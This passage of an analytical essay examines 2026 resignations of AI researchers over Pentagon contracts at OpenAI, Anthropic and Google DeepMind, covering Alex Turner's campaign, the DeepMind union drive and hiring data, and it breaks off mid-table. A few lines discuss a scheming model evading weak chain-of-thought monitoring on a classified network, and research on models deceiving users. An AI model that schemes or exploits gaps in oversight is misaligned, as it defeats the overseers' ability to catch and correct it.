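Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned on March 7 over the Pentagon agreement. Nolan quoted her as saying that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got." She complained that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails.

Events support the complaint about haste. OpenAI announced its red lines on February 28 and had to add surveillance language two days later. Amodei wrote that OpenAI had called the announcement confusing. Kalinowski left five days after the amendment, so it didn't persuade her to stay. Perhaps she still thought the language was too weak, or perhaps she left because of how OpenAI had made the decision, which the amendment didn't change. She also worked on robotics, which is closer to autonomous weapons than most work at OpenAI,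 and she may have thought harder than most colleagues about where her projects could lead.

On March 10, Nolan wrote that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the dispute. That was 11 days after the deal, too early to count anyone who was waiting for shares to vest before leaving, like the hypothetical researcher in the DeepMind example.

Max Schwarzer, who is sometimes added to the list, did not work mainly on safety, and the reasons he gave for moving to Anthropic in March would have applied without any Pentagon deal.

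Some critics spoke out and kept their jobs, at least at first. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that an OpenAI alignment researcher and a research scientist publicly criticized the agreement. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, so the first of these critics worked on safety. WrittenlyHub is a little-known site, and the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, at least one safety researcher at OpenAI publicly objected to the deal, while the best-known person to leave over it worked on robots.

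OpenAI also gave its safety researchers a reason to stay. It promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop" on the military's use of its models and would help improve the systems. A researcher who believed the Pentagon would use AI regardless could do more in that role than from outside. But only staff with clearances could take part, and the rest would have to trust colleagues who were forbidden to tell them much. The Zurich experiments suggest that people with strong scruples resist the argument for reducing harm from inside more than its logic would predict.

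Once the Pentagon stopped using Claude for war work, Anthropic's safety staff could no longer improve how soldiers used it. After March, a safety researcher who cared most about preventing accidents with military models had some reason to prefer OpenAI.

### Whether refusal helped Anthropic recruit and keep safety staff

Anthropic was attracting OpenAI's safety researchers long before the dispute. Jan Leike, who had complained about safety culture when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, joined Anthropic the same month. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Claude was already running on classified networks, and Anthropic had held its Pentagon contract for six months, but this defense work didn't stop her from taking the job, whatever she thought of it.

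This history makes the effect of the refusal hard to isolate. If one in ten of the 93 OpenAI employees who had signed the letter by February 28 later moved to Anthropic, that would be about nine people, probably spread over a year or more, and some of them would have moved anyway. Nobody could distinguish these moves from the usual ones between the two companies without asking each person why they had left.

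Recruits' statements don't settle whether the dispute influenced their moves. Schwarzer may have had it in mind when he praised Anthropic's "values," but the word could refer to many other things. New employees also have reason to be tactful about a former employer whose shares they may still own.

There is a better theoretical case that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit and keep safety researchers. Google had deleted its weapons pledge, but Anthropic kept to its limits after the government had threatened it and while a rival was ready to take over the work. Adevărul reports Anthropic's estimate that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Principles are easy to publish, so an expensive refusal gives staff much stronger evidence that managers mean what they say.

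Anthropic kept a limit on a customer's conduct, but that doesn't prove it will delay its own profitable model when a safety team asks. It might refuse the Pentagon and still yield to competition from OpenAI. The refusal should have done more to reassure safety researchers worried about surveillance and weapons than those worried about a race to release dangerous models.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. Candidates who joined in 2026 could expect to gain from the listing, whatever they thought of Hegseth. Staff of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before selling shares, after which they give up much less money by leaving. If departures from Anthropic rise in 2027, the cause may well be this new wealth, and it would be a mistake to read them as disappointment with the company's stand.

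Anthropic's limits did not keep every safety researcher either. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the company, resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before Hegseth met Amodei. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in crisis on many fronts, including AI, and that people at Anthropic and elsewhere find it hard to let their values govern what they do. He did not cite military contracts, and he planned to return to Britain and study poetry. If he had left three weeks later, many commentators would probably have connected his resignation to the Pentagon. Some departures from OpenAI in March may likewise have had nothing to do with its agreement.

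### Missing limits, military work or the government itself

The public statements mostly fit the view that AI staff object more to a lack of limits on military work than to the work itself. Kalinowski accepted that AI has an important role in national security. The joint letter's signatories objected to only two uses, whereas the Google employees who protested Project Maven in 2018 wanted the company out of military work altogether. In surveys from 2019 to 2021, most AI professionals accepted some military uses, and opposition rose as human supervision fell.

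But a petition with modest demands also attracts people who want more. Someone who opposed every military contract would still have preferred a contract with limits to one without, and had nothing to lose by signing. The organizers also needed names from two rival companies, so they had reason to ask only for what nearly everyone could support. The signatures therefore show how many people wanted at least these two limits, but not how many would have been content with them.

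Some tech workers wanted more than better contract terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes another statement, whose signatories told the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances." They also demanded openness about contracts with "other repressive state agencies," including the immigration authorities.

The mention of immigration agencies suggests a different objection, to the government then in office. Under "any lawful use" terms, a company has to trust officials to interpret the law, and an employee who distrusts those officials will want limits they can't reinterpret. The same employee might have accepted identical terms under a previous administration. Altman was criticizing this attitude when he objected to companies dropping democratic norms because of who is in power. His criticism has some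 force, since elected governments, not software companies, are supposed to decide how a country defends itself. It is weaker against Anthropic's surveillance limit, because Amodei objected that existing law would permit such surveillance under any president.

A lab that wants to keep employees who object to defense work needs to know which of these attitudes they hold. OpenAI's amendment could satisfy only those who wanted firmer limits. People who distrust a particular administration might accept the same contract after an election, but the lab could lose them before then.

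Safety researchers who backed the red line on weapons because today's models are unreliable would have to reconsider if careful tests showed that newer models made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The red line on surveillance might matter more to them with each new model, because a more capable model could assemble more records about more people.

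## Google's classified contract and the resignations of 2026

Google signed a contract for classified work on April 27, 2026, two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms and OpenAI accepted a version of them. At least four Google employees have since resigned and publicly blamed the contract, in whole or in part. Only one of them, Alex Turner, is known to have worked on AI safety.

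### The terms that leavers cite

The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

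Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Turner also objected to this term, which would let a customer undo refusals that safety researchers had trained into the model.

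Bullock thought OpenAI had obtained firmer guarantees on surveillance, but he warned that less of its contract is public and that unpublished clauses could weaken those guarantees.

### The letter, and how staff found out

As the negotiations neared their end, employees of DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse classified work. Reported numbers of signatories differ mainly because they date from different days. Close to 600 people had signed the letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and more than 600 by the week the deal was signed. By May 4 the total was about 1,000, but that figure comes from one unnamed DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Some articles still used the April figure in October.

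More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The signatories argued that Google could guarantee it would not be associated with serious harm only by rejecting all classified work. At least one signatory, Turner, would have accepted classified work under binding limits, but he signed because he thought refusing all of it was better than having no limits.

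Google did not tell its staff that it had signed the contract. In a routine internal newsletter on the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, expressed support for an emerging "consensus" on lawful use of AI but did not mention a contract. Employees shared news stories in group chats, and Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group.

Senior managers had spent March assuring staff that Google would not accept such terms. Turner didn't believe them and circulated a memo predicting that Google would give in, citing its many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and the vagueness of its AI principles since 2025. He doesn't think he changed any senior colleague's mind. Employees who trusted the assurances had little reason to organize until it was too late.

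Google's public defense has been brief. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that a spokesperson told the BBC in October that Google reviews all public-sector contracts for compliance with its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. Google also described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract.

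Nolan wrote that Google could make a fuller case for signing, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms and a refusal would have carried legal and business risks. What happened to Anthropic showed that those risks were real. But they explain only why Google signed a contract, not why it apparently accepted less favorable terms than OpenAI had obtained.

Managers also gave the reassurance that the Pentagon would only have access through an API, which customers use to send requests to a model. Normally the company runs the model itself and can inspect those requests. Turner guessed that for classified work Google would instead put servers inside the government's own isolated network, where Google could see nothing. If he is right, the managers' claim was true, but limiting access to an API offered no protection.

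### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, according to Mint. He began his campaign after federal officers from the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed two people in January 2026 and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies the following month, he also set out to stop a military contract without limits.

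He rejected the methods that had worked against Project Maven. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought the company had learned to withstand sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers. AI labs depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He believed that Google would not change course if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way if ten of its stars were ready to leave.

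Turner soon narrowed the ten to one, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. He thought Pichai could easily break up a large group by offering a few senior members retention bonuses of $15 million. Once some accepted, nobody would know who was still committed, and each person would conclude that quitting alone was pointless. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner thought Dean had in a sense already agreed to leave.

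Turner still wanted Dean to feel that colleagues supported him. On February 26 he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disliked organizing in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition to Dean, probably the one that press reports said had more than 100 signatures. Turner also encouraged Dean to sign the March court brief supporting Anthropic, and recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed it. Several senior colleagues indicated that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

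On March 17 Turner went to lunch with Dean carrying a 25-page proposal. He had worked out what Dean could ask for, because he expected a vague demand to produce a bad contract that looked slightly better. The main provisions were:

- Google would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defense.
- The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts, with two of its seven seats for the cloud division and a ten-day cap on delays.
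- Pichai could overrule the review body, but Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff.

The last provision would have made it hard for Google to abandon its limits quietly. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, though he does not name them. He suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the contract 26 days after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

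Turner left on June 9. He did not look for a job at a rival lab and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes him as an independent alignment researcher, and he wrote that he was unemployed, so he has stayed in the field without working at a lab.

His case is the clearest example of a safety researcher leaving over military work, though the contract was probably not the only cause. He began thinking about leaving in February, when he realized that Google would probably sign, and wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. He believes he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google had refused. The signing may have hastened a departure that was already likely, although the prospect of the deal had led him to consider leaving.

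The campaign didn't properly test his theory, because Dean seems never to have threatened to resign. Still, some Pentagon officials were reluctant in March to rely on Google, partly because of the Maven protest and partly because prominent Google researchers had signed the court brief. Turner thinks his organizing contributed to this. But the officials' reluctance did not prevent the contract or lead to any binding limits.

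### Whether a seat at the table achieved anything

Hassabis has argued for influencing Google from within. He told his biographer that he had first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone. When he could not get DeepMind an independent legal structure, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue arose. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

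Turner replied that a person at the table faces the same crisis as a board, with less transparency and with shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. He said Hassabis had been at the table for every contract in the dispute. In his view, the Pentagon deal was perhaps the clearest red line that Gemini would ever face, and employees who raised ethical concerns did not get one binding provision. He asked "What steering?" of those who stay to steer, because he could not see when they would win anything if they could win nothing then.

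Dean, Hassabis and other senior Google staff had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but the company had since given up the right to prevent its models from being used for them. Turner argued that these staff could explain how staying fitted the pledge, say they no longer held it, or quit. In his view, if they stayed and said nothing, managers and governments would learn that safety people do not act even when their own limits are crossed, and would discount their later promises.

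One weakness in this argument is that Turner could see only the final terms, which could have been the same whether nobody pushed or several people pushed hard and lost. He conceded that Hassabis might have averted something worse, and he knew of one senior person who had worked hard to stop the deal. Google also withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so people inside the company can sometimes block weapons work. Turner answered that a review can stop only uses the reviewers know about, and that Google has no specific use to review once the Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose on a network Google can't see.

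A defender could also say that he chose the hardest possible test, because the Pentagon was threatening suppliers that refused. He agrees that it would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway, but he thought Google should then have withdrawn, and that a second large refusal might have emboldened others. Safety researchers mostly hope to influence how a lab tests a model and whether it delays a release. Someone who failed to change the Pentagon contract might still win those arguments, since no government is threatening the company over them.

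Turner disputed that the contract was separate from safety work. DeepMind's plans for catching a deceptive model rely heavily on people checking its "chain of thought," the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of scheming. He argued that on a classified network, no trained overseers would do this checking unless the military developed the expertise itself. A rogue model there would be weakly supervised and have access to powerful decision-makers. This is a serious reason for a safety researcher to object to the deal, but it could equally be a reason to stay, since somebody has to design monitoring that the military can run without Google's help.

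The best argument for staying is that, if objectors resign, new researchers could replace them. An anonymous DeepMind employee warned of this kind of selective exit, saying that continued resignations by those who oppose military work could bring a "changing of the guard," according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. But the warning justifies staying only if objectors keep objecting. A safety researcher who stays and never raises the subject preserves the mix of private opinion at the lab but does not influence its decisions.

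The safety staff who stayed at DeepMind have said little publicly about their reasons. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May hoped only for more transparency, and may not have worked on safety. Those who stayed may approve of the contract or think that other risks matter more. They may also find it hard to explain their decision without criticizing their employer, and some British staff had signed away the right to do that.

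### The other resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, resigned in June. He sent colleagues a letter titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). He complained that Google had quietly abandoned its carbon-neutral goals, and that under the current US government "any lawful purpose" had already included violations of international law. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes him calling himself a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He also said nobody had debated the deal inside the company.

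Better contract terms might have answered some of Mayrhofer's complaints, but he is a pacifist and probably would have left anyway. Although he wasn't a safety researcher, his departure bears on the claim that military contracts help labs recruit. The contract drove out a security specialist whose job was to protect phones from attackers, which is close to the experience such contracts are supposed to bring into a lab.

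Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote when he learned of the contract in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. He did not resign until early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for deploying AI "safely and responsibly in military and classified settings," that current models were "not robust enough," and that Google could not veto the Pentagon's uses or see much of them.

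Nothing in the reports suggests that Kirsch worked mainly on AI safety, but he objected on safety grounds to an unreliable system running where its makers could not monitor it. Many safety researchers would object to such a system in a hospital or a power station too.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, taking sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm.

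Biddle contrasted Liguori with a wave of AI researchers who had recently quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. This distinction matters for the departure claim because, in the autumn of 2026, people worried about loss of control and people angry about military contracts were both leaving AI companies, but mostly gave different reasons in public. A DeepMind employee similarly told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that AI workers in the United States worry more about existential risk than about contracts with war departments.

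The letter drew about 1,000 signatures and four people resigned publicly. That is one resignation for every 250 signatures, close to the rate of one for every 330 over Maven. The comparison is rough because most of the people who resigned over Maven never gave their names in public, and the 2026 count leaves out anyone who left Google quietly.

### Fear of retaliation

Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk." Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

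Employees judge the danger of protesting partly by what has happened to others. Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus in 2024. In May 2026 an engineer who had handed out leaflets at DeepMind's London offices brought a legal claim against the company for unfair dismissal (Booth, 2026, *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*). By contrast, Turner and Kirsch both attacked the contract on social media while they still worked at DeepMind, and neither lost his job for it. Both were research scientists whom Google would have struggled to replace, so a junior engineer could reasonably expect less patience.

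Liguori also disclosed that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and said it made no exception for whistleblowing. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* notes that British law voids any term that would prevent a legally protected disclosure. But that protection covers only certain subjects, such as crimes and dangers to health and safety. One employee also thought the clause intimidated people even if no court would enforce it.

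Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. Liguori described it to the BBC on October 21, and nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google then dropped the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires. Current staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Steinhorn reported that by December the company was considering amending those. Google may have been planning the change already, but it made this concession within days of a publicized resignation, after an internal complaint had failed to produce it.

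The outcome matters particularly to safety researchers because the clause could have silenced someone who left to warn about a dangerous model. The clause also gave British staff who resigned over the contract before November a reason to go quietly, so the public cases are probably an undercount.

### Jeff Dean and the problem of attribution

In July, Turner criticized Dean for staying at Google despite the 2018 pledge. Dean left in August. On August 5, Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honored the pledge, but that no public information showed he had left because of the Pentagon deal. These claims don't fit together well, since Dean honored the pledge only if he left because of it.

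Dean's departure was plausibly linked to the contract. He had signed the pledge and the court brief, had written publicly against mass surveillance, and left within about 100 days of the contract. But he could also have left for other reasons. News of his departure came on the same day that Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai announced changes to DeepMind's teams and told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work." Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described serious problems at the lab that were unrelated to the Pentagon.

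| | Work at Google | Departure in 2026 | Publicly stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | AI safety research | June 9 | The contract, which he had tried to stop |
| René Mayrhofer | Director of Android platform security | Resigned in June | Pacifism, the contract, climate goals, lack of internal debate |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, co-leader of Gemini | August | None that mention the contract |
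| Andreas Kirsch | Senior research scientist | Early October | No veto, poor oversight, unreliable models |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer | Late October | Work with the US and Israeli militaries, doubts about AI's benefits |

The other four people in the table all said that the contract was a reason for leaving. Dean has not, and without such a statement the pledge theory is too flexible to be useful. Turner took Dean's staying as a sign that he had not put up a fight, then described him as keeping his word when he left. Dean should be left out of the count until he explains why he left. Including him would not add a safety researcher anyway.

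His departure also came too late to help Turner's plan, because by August Google had held the contract for three months.

### The union at DeepMind

Organizing had begun at DeepMind's London office in 2025. On May 5, eight days after Google signed the contract, the unions Communication Workers Union and Unite formally asked the company to recognize them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the organizers wanted an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the deleted weapons pledge, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

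Only existing members of the Communication Workers Union voted on whether to unionize at DeepMind, with 98% in favor, though several headlines announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionize. Google pointed out to Fortune that there had been no vote of employees in general, so the 98% figure doesn't show how most of the office felt.

On May 20 Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative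 box-ticking exercise." Google said it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith.

In November Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, organize among about 7,000 of its other British employees, saying it was complying with new employment law. The agreement excludes DeepMind, for which UA.News expects a separate arrangement (*Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*).

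Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that a vote covering 1,200 people was coming soon. The organizers hoped that more than half would take part. WIRED had described the group as roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, so it is uncertain how many of DeepMind's safety researchers could vote.

If the unions win, Google will argue that they cannot legally bargain over its choice of customers, though Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggested that a union could still embarrass the company. The organizers' cleverest demand may be the right to refuse work, because it concerns what an employee has to do and so looks more like a working condition than a ban on military sales does.

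Such a right would restore the option that respondents in the 2019 and 2020 surveys preferred, avoiding the project while keeping the job. It would be easy to apply to a team building software for a particular army, but it would do little for safety researchers who test Gemini itself.

The organizers have also discussed "research strikes," in which staff would stop doing work that significantly improves Google's main products. If safety researchers stopped testing Gemini, they might delay a release, or Google might release the model with less testing. A strike limited to people who make the model more capable would put pressure on Google without that risk, but safety staff would have little part in it.

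The employees Steinhorn interviewed believed they had unusual leverage because Google can't easily replace them and worries about losing them, though their support for the union may make them optimistic. Unlike Turner's plan, theirs does not depend on a single famous colleague, and nobody has to resign to make it work. But it covers only the London office, so Turner, who worked in California, could not have voted.

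## What hiring and departure figures show

Four people publicly blamed Google's classified contract for their resignations in 2026, but that is too few to show whether the company was losing researchers faster than usual. Hiring and departure figures are better evidence. They show that Google DeepMind has become much less competitive as an employer since 2023, probably in large part for reasons unrelated to the military. No published dataset seems to count safety researchers separately, so the figures reveal little about them.

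### DeepMind's decline

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it probably missed some researchers who publish little about their careers.

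In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major lab in any region. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left.

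The fall may look steeper than it was. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, so some Brain staff may have counted as arrivals in the quarter where the comparison starts. Internal transfers are still DeepMind's largest source of recruits, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. The last quarter in the comparison was also only about half over when Zeki compiled its figures.

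Zeki put the 2025 ratio of arrivals to departures at 22 to 1 for Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for Meta. These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If a lab's staff grows by a share g in a year and a share d of the original staff leaves, it must have hired g + d, so the ratio is (g + d) / d. The last column below shows this ratio at Zeki's growth rates, assuming every lab loses 10% of its staff a year.

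| | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Arrivals per departure if 10% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 4 |

Even if researchers were equally happy at all three labs, Anthropic's ratio would be about four times DeepMind's because Anthropic is growing so much faster. OpenAI's ratio is lower than its growth would suggest and implies that about a fifth of its staff leave each year. These estimates are rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years.

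### A second dataset

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that follows careers through LinkedIn profiles, measured the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they describe DeepMind before most of its recent troubles.

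SignalFire also found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, and eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. DeepMind kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, and its size partly explains why it still lost so many more people to Anthropic than it gained. If two labs each lost the same share of their staff to the other, the larger one would lose more people. SignalFire noted that DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team, but still found the scale of the movement striking.

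The SignalFire and Zeki datasets roughly agree about Meta but disagree about Anthropic. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025; Zeki's figure was three. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that engineering teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing two to three times as fast as they were losing people, far below Zeki's ratio of 22 to 1 for Anthropic.

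Zeki's figure for Anthropic is more plausible. If a lab grew by 152% in a year with only three arrivals per departure, it would have lost the equivalent of 76% of its original staff, which doesn't fit with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of employees stay for two years. But SignalFire counted a wider range of engineers over a different period, so the two firms' figures may not be comparable.

### How much the Pentagon contract can explain

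Google signed its classified contract on April 27, 2026, so it was in force for about four of the roughly 40 months over which DeepMind's ratio fell. Zeki's reported figures cover only the beginning and end of the fall, so they don't show how much of it came before the contract. A good part must have, because SignalFire published its 11 to 1 figure in May 2025 and DeepMind's loss of hiring share in Europe also began well before the contract.

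This doesn't rule out an effect from defense work in general. DeepMind staff protested against sales to Israel's defense ministry in 2024, and Google deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. Some people may have left over those disputes before the Pentagon contract was publicly known.

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. Meta and OpenAI also do defense work, and together they attracted more of the leavers than Anthropic did. Anthropic itself was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks for the first half of that year. It became an obvious choice for someone who objected to the Pentagon's terms only after it refused them in late February.

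If objections to the contract were driving many departures, Anthropic's share should have risen after April at the expense of Meta and OpenAI, but a single figure for the whole year can't show whether it did. Some moves may also have come too late for Zeki to record, because DeepMind has held some staff to noncompete agreements of six to 12 months, Fortune (2025) reported. A researcher under a 12-month agreement who resigned in May 2026 could not start at a rival until spring 2027.

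Current and former employees mostly gave other explanations:

- **Pay and shares.** Rivals such as Meta and Microsoft made offers heavy in cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered shares that could soar once the companies went public. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee told Nolan. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff.
- **Limits on publishing.** In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some work on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that DeepMind's losses coincided with the new rules.
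- **Falling behind.** Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines by August 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put Google's models about six months behind the best on coding.
- **Morale.** One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time." Others were unhappy about losing the freedom to do long-term science. Of the 29 authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left.

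Pay and shares probably explain the most, because they account for where people went as well as why they left. Delays and low morale would make any offer more tempting. The limits on publishing may matter most for safety researchers, though. According to the Financial Times, the new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, such as a paper showing that a model deceives its users. A safety researcher could have left DeepMind over these rules without having any view on the Pentagon.

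Nolan wrote that many employees barely noticed the Pentagon deal, although for others it was "existential." Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* listed resignations over the deal among Google's difficulties in August, separately from late models and the loss of top researchers to competitors. It also reported that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whose reasons for leaving are disputed, was starting a company with three senior colleagues. Hurd had noticed a growing number of DeepMind researchers starting companies and taking friends with them.

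Other companies were losing prominent staff too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, a well-funded AI startup, had lost four of its co-founders within a year. The market for AI researchers was so active in 2026 that DeepMind would probably have lost many people even if Google had turned the Pentagon down.

### How many safety researchers there are

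All these figures cover researchers and engineers in general. Zeki compared the specialties of people joining and leaving DeepMind and could perhaps do the same for safety, but its reported results cover fields such as language models, computer vision and robotics. SignalFire (2026), published two months after Google's contract, estimated that legal staff make up 2.3% of the workforce at frontier labs, but it has no category for safety.

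There are too few safety researchers for their departures to noticeably affect Zeki's totals. A rough count from 2025 found about 600 people worldwide working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 in related work such as policy, for a total of about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the technical staff, about 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those 85 people equal about 0.4% of the number Zeki tracked.

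The count relies on guesses based on organizations' websites and is probably too low. It misses people who do safety work at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. It also lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The labs' true figures could easily be twice as high, and they have probably grown since 2025.

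On teams this small, it is hard to tell whether a rise in departures is due to chance. Suppose DeepMind had 30 safety researchers and each had a 10% chance of leaving in a normal year. On average, three would leave. If the contract doubled that rate, the average would be six, but six or more would also leave by chance in about one normal year out of 14. Even an outsider with perfect records would need to see seven departures, almost a quarter of the team, to consider chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

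A lab could lose much of its ability to spot one kind of danger even if its total departure rate looked ordinary. A group of 30 might include only three or four people who know how to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. If two of them left, the remaining one or two would have to train replacements while also testing the next model. People at the lab would notice the loss long before an outsider could.

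Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A lab that lost five safety researchers over a military contract could therefore quickly hire five capable juniors, provided the contract didn't put them off too. But juniors wouldn't know the lab's models as well, and they are less likely to oppose a manager who wants to release a model early.

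### What safety staff said when they left

Without a dataset, the best evidence of people's motives is their public statements. The table covers nine well-documented cases from January 2024 to the summer of 2026, including those of policy staff who worked on the risks of advanced AI. It is not complete, and several people gave more than one reason.

| Main stated reason | Who left | Number |
|---|---|---|
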